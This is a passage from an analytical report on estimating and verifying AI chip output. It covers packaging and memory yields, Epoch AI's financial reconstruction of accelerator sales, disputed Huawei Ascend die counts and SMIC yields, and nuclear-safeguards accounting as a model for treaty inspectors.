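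Both numbers may change with hybrid bonding, the next method of joining memory dies, which presses copper pads directly together without solder. The industry had expected to introduce it with HBM5, but Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process-control problems could delay it. Dishing means that polishing leaves shallow hollows in the copper, which can prevent the pads from meeting.

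Packaging yield may also depend on who made the memory. He told the August summit that shortages were pushing buyers to use several suppliers, whose parts differ in mechanical and thermal properties, and that this made the process harder to control. An inspector who knows the yield with one supplier's parts may therefore not be able to apply it to another's.

### A loss that appears in two counts

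When a package fails, the manufacturer usually loses everything in it. With the example's inputs, about 7,700 of every 100,000 packages would fail. They would contain about 15,500 compute dies and 61,800 memory stacks, of which about 13,500 dies and 57,800 stacks would have been sound before assembly.

This waste gives an inspector a check, because for every two compute dies lost in a failed package, eight memory stacks should be missing too. Suppose a plant diverts 10,000 compute dies and invents 5,000 failed packages to explain the loss. The plant would then also have to record the loss of 40,000 stacks that it never used. It could hide the stacks or sell them secretly, but the memory makers are separate companies, and their delivery records would show how many it received.

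The check would miss a plant that diverted complete, working accelerators and reported them as failures, because dies and memory would then disappear in the right proportion. To catch this, the inspector would have to see the failed packages and retest a sample. The inspector also has to do the calculation separately for each product, since the number of memory stacks varies, and allow for memory that breaks or sits in storage before assembly.

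Outsiders already use memory shipments to infer where packaging takes place. TrendForce reports that about $1.3 billion of HBM went to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan fell below $3 billion. Analysts took this as a sign that Intel's Malaysian plants were packaging accelerators made from TSMC's dies, since Intel is thought to be the only company there able to do so at scale. An inspector would need the price per stack to convert these customs values into a number of stacks, and would still not know how many ended up in working accelerators. If the analysts are right, an inspector would need records from at least two packaging companies in different countries to account for TSMC's wafers.

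### What rework can recover

Some failed packages can be repaired without being taken apart. HBM has spare rows of memory cells and spare data connections that can replace faulty ones. Manufacturers can also harvest packages at this stage, disabling as much as a whole memory stack. If the manufacturer in the example could also sell packages with one bad stack, the share it could sell would rise from 92.3 to 96.0 percent.

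Physically replacing a part is harder. While only solder holds a die in place, a technician can remove it by reheating the joints, though the heat may damage neighbouring parts. Manufacturers then fill the gap under the dies with a resin that hardens, and removing a die after that usually destroys it or the interposer. Testing a partly built package before adding the most expensive parts can limit the loss. In some newer designs, small electrical components sit inside the substrate, and Counterpoint Research warns that one faulty component then means scrapping the entire package.

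Rework adds another ambiguity to reported yields. If a plant repairs 2,000 of the 7,700 failures in the example, its yield is 92.3 percent before rework and 94.3 percent after, and it could report either figure. Replacing a faulty memory stack would use a ninth stack for an accelerator that contains eight, so the inspector would find memory missing with no matching loss of compute dies.

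## What financial reconstructions of chip output show

Analysts without factory records can use published financial figures to estimate how many accelerators chip designers sold and how many wafers those accelerators needed. Designers publish their revenue and the value of their unsold stock, and TSMC publishes its revenue from each process. The fullest public attempt is a model that the research organisation Epoch AI released in May 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators that run mostly in the two companies' own data centres.

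Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the model estimates how many wafers and how much CoWoS capacity and HBM the four designers used, and compares these amounts with separate estimates of world supply. The remaining supply goes into a row labelled "Other".

### From revenue to accelerators

The number of accelerators comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales. For Nvidia, the database's *Methodology* takes quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The price range for H100s and H200s sold in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of revenue corresponds to between 312,500 and 400,000 chips. This calculation doesn't use yield. Yield has a small role in the estimate for Google, because the price Google pays for a TPU is itself estimated from production costs.

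Nvidia and Amazon have disclosed a few totals that test the method.

| Chips | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | about 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

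Nvidia's figures exclude China. Jensen Huang gave the Blackwell total as 6 million, counting the two dies in each package separately. The H100 and H200 result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly after a corrected version of the model gave a higher chip count than Nvidia had disclosed.

The Trainium2 estimate relied on the size of two Amazon data centres and a guess at their share of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI replaced it with Amazon's own figure in March 2026, a correction unrelated to yield. A revision that January, also unrelated to yield, changed the assumed mix of TPU generations and the profit margin on them. It raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent but their estimated number by only about 5 percent.

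### Production lags and unsold stock

To match sales with production, Epoch AI assumes that chips are sold 10 weeks after their wafers are finished and 8 weeks after packaging starts. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the model assigns 10/13 (77 percent) of the wafers for one quarter's sales to the previous quarter, along with two thirds of the packaging and memory.

The true lags vary, and the documents give different figures for them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks for wafers, while a separate Epoch AI analysis used 16. The difference matters because production is growing quickly. The four designers' spending on components rose from $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about 27 percent a quarter. If wafer use grew at that rate, using a lag of 12 weeks instead of 10 would change the number of wafers expected in a quarter by about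 4 percent, and using 16 instead of 10 would change it by about 12 percent.

The model starts with finished wafers because TSMC's revenue comes from wafers it has shipped. The model therefore omits line yield, the share of started wafers that are finished. An inspector counting wafer starts would have to account for the wafers lost during production and the months that a wafer spends in the fab.

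Sales figures also exclude chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Companies record stock at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI divides the value of the stock by an estimated production cost per chip. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of stock in January 2026, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods and another $8.8 billion was partly finished. These totals cover all of Nvidia's products, and Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent relates to data-centre GPUs. Raising that share from 70 to 80 percent adds $880 million of finished goods, or about 137,000 accelerators at Epoch AI's estimated production cost of about $6,400 per B200.

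For AMD, the assumed share ranges from 15 to 70 percent. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to partners, so their balance sheets do not show unfinished accelerators. The model instead extrapolates from their earlier output. Some companies publish better data. For example, Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436.

Export controls left Nvidia with large unsold stocks. Epoch AI estimates that the $1.9 billion of H20s the company wrote down in April 2025 amounted to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips, or nearly two quarters of sales. Independent reports gave the same range, which supports the estimated production cost per chip. According to Reuters, Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the number of H100s and H200s combined that it sold in the last quarter of 2024.

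Those H200s would have used about 16,000 wafers, assuming 63 die sites per wafer, a die yield of 70 percent and a packaging yield of 97 percent. An inspector who compared wafers with sales would find 700,000 accelerators missing even if every yield figure were exact. Visiting the warehouses would explain the gap more reliably than improving the yield estimate.

Export controls also led AMD to write down $800 million of MI308X chips, its accelerators for China. It reversed $360 million of the write-down when it obtained export licences and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI removes those sales from its ordinary count to avoid counting the same chips twice.

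### From accelerators back to wafers

With the number of accelerators settled, the model applies the yield chain from the first section in reverse:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The number of dies per wafer here already accounts for accelerators with several compute dies. The formulas for CoWoS capacity and HBM also include packaging yield, but not die yield.

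Epoch AI estimates that die yields on advanced processes are typically 50 to 85 percent, with larger dies at the lower end. For CoWoS-S, the mature version of the packaging process, it assumes yields of 95 to 99 percent. Blackwell needs a newer version, CoWoS-L, which Epoch assumes is less reliable even after improvements in 2025. Neither TSMC nor the chip designers supplied these estimates.

To combine the uncertainties, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing random values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. It draws most of the inputs from triangular distributions, which are defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. It draws each input independently, which probably makes the range too narrow, because die yield and packaging yield tend to fall together.

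### How much of the spread comes from yield

Epoch AI's estimate of the B200 accelerator's production cost uses a die yield of 40 to 70 percent, with 60 percent most likely, and a CoWoS-L packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent. The packaging range is below the 98 percent or more that TSMC reported in 2026 for packages in high-volume production.

The B200's dies measure about 800 mm². At 0.1 randomly scattered defects per cm², yield would be 60 percent if about 36 percent of each die's area could tolerate defects. If 60 percent of the area could, as in one of the earlier harvesting examples, yield would be about 73 percent, above the top of the range. The estimate therefore implies either less effective harvesting than in that example or more defects per cm².

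If packaging yield also follows a triangular distribution over its range, with 80 percent most likely, multiplying the two yields gives a median of 45 percent, and the middle 90 percent of results run from 35 to 55 percent. If all packaging yields in the range were equally likely, that interval would be 34 to 57 percent. For 10,000 finished wafers with 63 die sites each, the narrower interval corresponds to 111,000 to 175,000 accelerators, about 22 percent either side of the median.

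Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 201,000 B200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 5 percent chance that the true number was below 172,000. To compare this uncertainty with the effect of yield, the next table shows how many finished wafers those sales would have required, assuming the uncertainty is proportionally the same in both directions.

| What is uncertain | Wafers needed (middle 90% of results) |
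|---|---|
| Sales only | 12,000 to 16,500 |
| Yields only | 11,500 to 18,100 |
| Sales and yields | about 11,000 to 19,000 |

By this calculation, yield accounts for about two thirds of the variance, a measure of spread. If packaging yield were known exactly, die yield would still account for nearly 60 percent of the remaining variance. But knowing both yields would narrow the range only to the one in the top row, because sales would still be uncertain.

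The two-thirds figure applies to one new product. For a mature chip packaged with CoWoS-S, moving packaging yield from one end of its range to the other changes the wafer estimate by only about 4 percent. Yield matters far less to the estimate of accelerators than to the estimate of wafers. It affects the accelerator estimate through unsold stock, because a lower assumed yield makes each chip more expensive, so stock of the same value represents fewer chips.

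An analyst who knew how many wafers Nvidia received and how many accelerators it made could calculate the yield instead of assuming it, but TSMC does not publish wafer counts by customer. Even if it did, this calculation would count a stolen die as a defective one, so an inspector could not use the yield to look for theft.

### Checks against other estimates

TSMC's wafer output is an estimate too. Epoch AI divides the company's revenue from each process by a price per wafer. For the 3-nanometre process, it uses a price of $20,000, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. The process's revenue of $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025 therefore implies about 400,000 wafers at the central price, and between 364,000 and 471,000 across the range.

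SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made its own estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments in 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would remove the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

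The differences all run in the same direction and add up to 93,000 wafers over the year, or 8 percent. Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be the cause, since the real average depends on which customers buy and which version of the process they use. The prices in the last column only partly support this, because two of them are above the top of the model's range.

The model's estimates of CoWoS use are closer to JP Morgan's for Nvidia and AMD than for Google. For Nvidia in 2024, the model gives 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan gives 192,000. For AMD in 2025, the model gives 55,000 and JP Morgan 52,000. For Google in 2025, the model gives 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000. JP Morgan lists Google's packaging under Broadcom, which manages TPU production for Google but also works on chips for Meta, so some of the extra 15,000 wafers may belong to other customers. Global Semi Research estimated about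 80,000 wafers for Google.

Analysts share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Some of the model's figures for total CoWoS capacity come from the industry website SemiWiki, and Epoch AI also checks the results against SemiWiki's estimates of Google's and AMD's shares.

None of these comparisons tests die yield, and all of them would give the same results if the model's die yields were ten percentage points too high. The SemiAnalysis figures cover all 3-nanometre wafers, including those for phones, and depend mainly on the price per wafer. The CoWoS figures depend on packaging yield and the number of packages per wafer.

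### The "Other" row

The "Other" row is total supply minus the four designers' estimated use. It includes purchases by other companies, idle capacity, stock held by partners, and any error in either estimate.

The share of supply that the four designers did not use differs greatly between components. In 2025 they used about 90 percent of the HBM supply by value and 87 percent of CoWoS capacity, but only about 10 percent of advanced wafers. World output of those wafers was about 3.8 million by the model's estimate, so a 5 percent error would be about 190,000 wafers, half as many as the four designers used. Diverted AI dies would be impossible to find in the remainder, which consists mostly of phone and computer processors.

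The remainder for packaging is smaller, at about 84,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. That is still slightly more than Google's entire use, so a hidden programme as large as Google's could fit inside it. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' estimated use was 99 percent of the estimated supply, and in many of the model's random runs their use exceeded the supply. Epoch AI therefore trusts the annual remainders more than the quarterly ones.

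The remainder for HBM in the last quarter of 2024 was 36 percent of supply, or about $2.65 billion of memory. Epoch AI links part of this to Chinese companies, which reportedly stockpiled HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, those stacks would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or roughly half to two thirds of the remainder.

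The 16-gigabyte figure is inferred from the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910B. If the stacks held 24 gigabytes each, the shipments would be worth $2.0 to $2.5 billion and account for nearly all of the remainder.

The four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, leaving about a third over each quarter, so the 36 percent is not striking by itself. The fall in the remainder to 15 percent, about $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025 is better evidence, because one would expect it if Chinese buyers had lost access. Errors could have contributed to the fall, since the quarterly supply figures rely on one firm's estimates of each memory maker's market share.

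If the explanation is right, a financial reconstruction can detect a movement of millions of memory stacks but would miss much smaller ones. One percent of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2025 was $112 million, which at $15 per gigabyte would buy the memory for about 39,000 B200s.

### Could an intelligence agency get within 5 percent?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested that the United States and China could agree to destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reached a certain level of capability. Destruction is easier to verify than a promise about how chips will be used, but each side needs to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thought that intelligence agencies could probably estimate this to within 5 percent without much difficulty, partly because neither country is likely to start hiding chips until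 late, so ordinary business records will exist. Governments could improve the estimate by helping to prove their own totals.

One reader replied that this was plausible, even likely, but hard to be confident about. Public estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by 50 percent, and the reader doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American manufacturers' records.

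The reply also pointed out that deeper cuts require more accurate counts. If an agreement requires each side to destroy 90 percent of its chips, a country that hides 5 percent and destroys 90 percent of the rest keeps 14.5 percent of its original stock, which is 45 percent more than the agreement intended. If each side must destroy only half, the same hidden chips leave the country with 52.5 percent instead of 50.

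Greenblatt's figure seems more realistic for American chips than for Chinese ones. Epoch AI used only public documents and came within 8 percent of Nvidia's total for one generation and 15 percent for the next. An agency that obtained Nvidia's sales records could count accelerators directly, without estimating prices or yields.

China's stock is harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question in its title as unanswered, and tries to answer it by adding up the chips China has acquired and by working out how many its AI models would need. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and data on domestic production to put China's share of the AI computing power sold since 2022 at about 10 percent.

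Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China had a tenth of them, a 5 percent error in China's total would be 100,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of smuggled chips in the first section has a range of 1.3 million, thirteen times that error. Chips that China makes itself add further uncertainty, and where a manufacturer does not publish its sales, an analyst has to go back to counting dies and guessing yields.

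## Huawei's Ascend chips: teardowns, die counts and disputed yields

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outsiders estimate the number from dies, wafers and memory. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to a million, even though they broadly agree on the size of one large stock of dies.

Huawei's two main products in that period were the Ascend 910B, which has one compute die, and the more powerful 910C, which has two of the same dies.

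### Dies made in Taiwan

TSMC made the first Ascend 910 in 2019, but US restrictions cut Huawei off the following year. Analysts then assumed that Huawei had moved production to SMIC, China's largest foundry. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) repeated reports that SMIC made the 910C's compute dies, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* stated that TSMC had no involvement in the 910C.

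TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed a 910C, having taken apart a 910B the year before. According to Notebookcheck, teardown specialists found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the analysts had examined the same die in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making the die.

Huawei had obtained the dies through an intermediary. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC halted shipments to a Chinese customer in October 2024 while it investigated how one of its chips had got into a Huawei product.

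Patel and colleagues also write that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They don't say how many chips there were. If SMIC had made the dies in a quarter of all Ascends, investigators who opened ten random chips would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding only TSMC dies. Chips that reach a foreign laboratory are also unlikely to be a random sample. The teardowns prove that Huawei used TSMC dies in both products, but they don't rule out that SMIC made some of the dies.

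### From dies to accelerators

Patel and colleagues put the number of TSMC dies at 2.9 million. The US House Select Committee on China (2025) refers to nearly three million chips made for a Huawei shell company. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials who put the figure at more than 2 million. The three figures are compatible because CSIS gives only a minimum.

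It is less clear whether the 2.9 million includes dies that failed wafer test. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of these 666 mm² dies. If the count covers every die site, Huawei bought about 36,000 wafers. If it covers only working dies and 70 percent worked, Huawei bought about 52,000. TSMC's invoices would show how many wafers Huawei bought.

Patel and colleagues convert the dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That uses every die:

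800,000 + (2 × 1,050,000) = 2,900,000

Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs if none fail in packaging. CSIS heard from industry sources that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, which would leave about 750,000 working chips. CSIS gives both the die count and the survival rate but doesn't multiply them. The result appears in the headline of Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The next table applies the same survival rate to the larger die count.

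| Compute dies | Products | Accelerators with no packaging loss | Accelerators if 75% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | All 910C | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | All 910C | 1,450,000 | about 1,090,000 |
| 2.9 million | 800,000 dies for 910Bs, the rest for 910Cs | 1,850,000 | about 1,390,000 |

The last figure is probably too low, because a 910B has half as many compute dies and memory stacks as a 910C and so fewer parts that can fail. If each half of a 910C is equally likely to fail, about 87 percent of 910Bs would survive and the total would be 1.48 million.

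The highest number in the table is about two and a half times the lowest. The die count contributes a factor of 1.45 to that gap, packaging yield 1.33 and the choice of products 1.28. The product factor arises because Huawei gets more accelerators from the same dies by making 910Bs, not because the estimates disagree about silicon.

### What share of SMIC's dies work

Huawei could not rely on TSMC's dies indefinitely, so SMIC's yield matters more for later production. Published figures differ by a factor of two.

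| Yield | Good dies per wafer of 80 | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 16 | 910B dies with no defects that reduce performance | Industry sources who spoke to CSIS, early 2025 |
| About 30% | 24, if it refers to dies | The 910C, without distinguishing dies from packages | Estimate by Mizuho Securities, May 2025 |
| Nearly 40% | 32, if it refers to dies | Huawei's "latest AI chips" | Two anonymous people who spoke to the Financial Times, February 2025 |

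According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported that yield had doubled in a year from 20 to 40 percent and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. CSIS's sources said this was wrong and that yield was still 20 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work with reduced performance. Both figures could then be right, with a fifth of the dies fully functional and another fifth working at a lower grade. CSIS adds that Huawei's customers have little demand for the lower grade, so counting those dies would overstate useful output.

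Mizuho's figure reached the public third-hand, through TechNode's summary of a Wccftech article. It refers to the 910C, a finished package, so it may combine die losses and packaging losses. If 40 percent of dies work and 75 percent of packages survive, the combined yield is 30 percent. TechNode's summary doesn't confirm that Mizuho calculated it this way, but readers could easily mistake a die yield and a combined yield for conflicting estimates of the same thing.

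Yields of Huawei's phone processors allow a rough check on the Ascend estimates. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on the phone processors at 50 to 70 percent, and Epoch AI says one of them, the Kirin 9020, has an area of 137 mm². If the Ascend die had the same defect density, it would yield 3 to 18 percent under the Poisson model and 17 to 32 percent under the Seeds model, which assumes heavy clustering. Yields of 20 or 30 percent fall within the Seeds range, but 40 percent is above both ranges and would be plausible only if Huawei was also selling dies with faulty cores switched off. This favours CSIS's explanation, though CSIS's phone figure may come from the same sources as its Ascend figure.

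Yields have probably risen since. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called their assumptions about SMIC conservative and thought SMIC would very likely exceed them. CSIS also expected new equipment and higher volume to improve yields, but doubted that SMIC could match TSMC's best 7-nanometre yields, because TSMC had used extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy.

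### Fewer cores and smaller dies

Huawei's specifications contain hints about yield, though each has more than one possible explanation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared technical documents for the original 910 and the 910B. The original had 30 to 32 active AI cores, depending on the model, while the 910B had 20 to 25.

CSET offers two explanations. Both designs may have 32 cores, but SMIC's yields may be so low that Huawei could activate only 20 to 25 of them on the 910B. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more dies from SMIC's limited supply of wafers. CSET calculated that removing six cores from the original die would shrink it from 456 to 422 mm² and raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131.

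CSIS gives the 910B's die area as 666 mm², which is 46 percent larger than the old die. That rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. But Huawei also increased the chip's shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, so it may have built fewer cores to make room. Analysts could settle this by counting the cores on the die in a teardown.

CSET believes that Huawei later cut the top 910B model from 25 active cores to 24, which would have let more dies qualify and fits the low-yield explanation. The 910B also used TSMC dies, which complicates that explanation because TSMC's yields were presumably higher, but Huawei may have set a specification that dies from either foundry could meet.

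The 2026 generation, the Ascend 950, has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI infers that Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield because it expected to depend much more on SMIC. If the 910B die yields 20 percent, a Poisson model gives a defect density of 0.24 per cm². At that density, a 400 mm² die would yield 38 percent. A wafer has room for about 143 of these smaller dies, so about 54 would be good, enough for 27 two-die accelerators before packaging losses. A wafer of 910B dies would be enough for only eight 910Cs.

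Better yield accounts for only part of that gain. If yield had stayed at 20 percent, the extra die sites would still have raised the number of working dies from eight to 14. Huawei therefore had a reason to shrink the die even if SMIC's yield was not its main worry.

The Ascend 950 has a lower rated performance than the 910C. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) treats this as a possible sign that SMIC made few or none of the dies in earlier Ascends.

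### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output measure production capacity, while others measure sales. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that in June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity would be "at or below 200,000" chips. At the other extreme, Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million, according to The Wire China.

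| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 or fewer | Capacity to produce Ascend chips | Commerce Department assessment |
| 400,000 | Planned production: 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs | Financial Times report |
| 700,000 | Shipments of all Ascend 910 models | Mizuho Securities |
| 800,000 | Units produced | Model by Epoch AI |
| 805,000 | Shipments, including 653,000 910Cs | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
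| 1 million | Sales of AI chips | Nvidia's report to the US government |

Huawei's reported plan and SemiAnalysis's estimate differ more in dies than in accelerators. The plan for 400,000 accelerators needed 500,000 compute dies before any losses. The 805,000 accelerators in SemiAnalysis's estimate contain about 1.46 million dies, nearly three times as many, because most of them are 910Cs, which have two compute dies each.

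It is unclear from Kessler's statement whether capacity included packaging stored dies from TSMC. If the statement covered only dies from SMIC, it could be consistent with total shipments of 800,000. Nvidia had an interest in a high figure, since a strong Chinese competitor weakens the case for restricting Nvidia's exports.

Estimates also change as people repeat them. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give 805,000 for that year. They forecast that Huawei could make 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese memory alone. McGuire describes his high scenario of 800,000 for 2025 as twice the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published its slightly higher figure three months earlier.

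US officials reportedly concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Tom's Hardware contrasts this with a reported Huawei plan for 600,000. According to a report, the officials' figure influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The House Select Committee on China cited that report when it asked the Commerce Department for the underlying evidence. McGuire assumed 1 million Ascends of all types in a middle scenario and 2 million in a high one.

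Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, which it builds up from sources of memory.

| Product | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many Ascends Huawei expected to ship, but half of that total comes from a reported Huawei plan for the 950PR. Epoch AI also calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

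### Stored dies and stored memory

TSMC says it stopped production in 2024, but Huawei could put the dies TSMC had already made into accelerators in 2025 or 2026. If it did, Huawei's shipments would look too small for the number of wafers TSMC made in 2024 and too large for the number made in China in 2025, whatever the yield.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, before the 805,000 in 2025. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, shipments over the two years contained about 1.97 million dies. With a packaging yield of 75 percent for both products, Huawei would have used about 2.62 million dies. The TSMC stock could therefore have supplied the dies for every Ascend shipped in both years, without any from SMIC.

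The number of dies left over depends heavily on packaging yield. If every package worked and all the dies came from TSMC, Huawei would have entered 2026 with about 935,000 dies, enough for 467,000 more 910Cs. At a 75 percent yield, it would have had only 280,000 dies, enough for about 105,000 910Cs after further packaging losses, less than a quarter as many. Any dies that SMIC supplied would make the stock last longer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months.

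Estimates based on memory supply also depend on assumed yields. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million memory stacks that Chinese companies accumulated before the US controls of December 2024, assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, and subtracts those its accelerators had already used. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, the remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs in 2026. A yield of 75 percent would give 215,000, and a yield of 90 percent would give 410,000. Keeping the yield at 80 percent but raising Huawei's assumed share from 80 to 90 percent would also give 410,000, so the estimate depends on who owns the memory as well as on how much of it survives packaging.

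Epoch AI's forecast of 430,000 910Cs is higher than 280,000 because Epoch assumes that smuggled memory was used in place of some stockpiled memory in 2025, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

### How much of the disagreement comes from yield

The 2025 estimates differ by a factor of five, and SMIC's yield can account for at most a factor of two. If Kessler's 200,000 chips were all 910Cs with SMIC dies, making them would take about 33,000 wafers at a die yield of 20 percent and a packaging yield of 75 percent. At a die yield of 40 percent, the same number of wafers would produce 400,000 chips. Reaching 800,000 at that yield would take twice as many wafers, or dies from TSMC.

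Wafer capacity is uncertain too. CSIS reported that SMIC was producing 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month and aimed to reach 50,000 by the end of 2025, but phones and other customers compete for them. Patel and colleagues gave a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month for the end of that year. They also wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would make millions of Ascend dies a month. That cannot be right for the 910B, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910B dies.

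If capacity was at least 45,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, SMIC could have supplied all the dies for Epoch AI's 1.5 million accelerators at either disputed yield. Assuming a packaging yield of 80 percent, the dies would have taken about 22 percent of that capacity if the defect density matched a 20 percent yield on the 910B, and about 12 percent if it matched a 40 percent yield. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process that may have more defects, but these shares leave a lot of spare capacity to make up for them.

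Memory makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026, they forecast that it could make more than 5 million 910Cs with unlimited memory, but no more than 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The two forecasts differ about seventeenfold under the same assumptions about SMIC's yield.

Memory also explains why that forecast is so far below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. Epoch AI includes the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and accelerators with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Without these chips, its estimate falls to 240,000, close to the SemiAnalysis range, although the two estimates cover different products.

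The same check makes the officials' "few million" hard to believe. Three million working 910Cs would require 8 million dies at a packaging yield of 75 percent. To make them, SMIC would need about 42,000 wafers a month at a die yield of 20 percent, which is nearly all of its capacity, or 21,000 at 40 percent, which is about half. But each 910C has eight memory stacks, and Huawei would need 32 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. That is about two and a half times the stockpile that Chinese companies had built up, much of which Huawei had already used. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the main Chinese HBM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026.

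*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. Part of the memory shortage comes from CXMT, which has to improve its yields and convert more production lines to HBM. An inspector trying to predict Ascend output in 2026 would therefore learn more from CXMT's test records than from SMIC's.

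## How large a mismatch an inspector would have to accept

Analysts disagree widely about Huawei's output, partly because none of them can enter the factories. A treaty could let inspectors in, but they would still have to decide how many chips can be missing before they raise an alarm. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same decision since the 1970s, and chip inspectors could use much of their method.

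### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. The plant's operator measures the stock at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves and compares the result with the stock at the end. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

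MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A positive MUF means that the records show more material than was measured. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, MUF is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks inside equipment. Inspectors therefore calculate its standard error, σ, the typical size of the MUF that measurement error alone would produce. They raise an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold, traditionally two or three times σ.

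Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection probability, which is the chance that a diversion of a given size triggers an alarm, and the false-alarm probability, which is the chance that an honest plant triggers one. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as an example of a false-alarm probability, while an earlier edition gave 5 percent or less. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a software tutorial, describes 5 percent a year as common. False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

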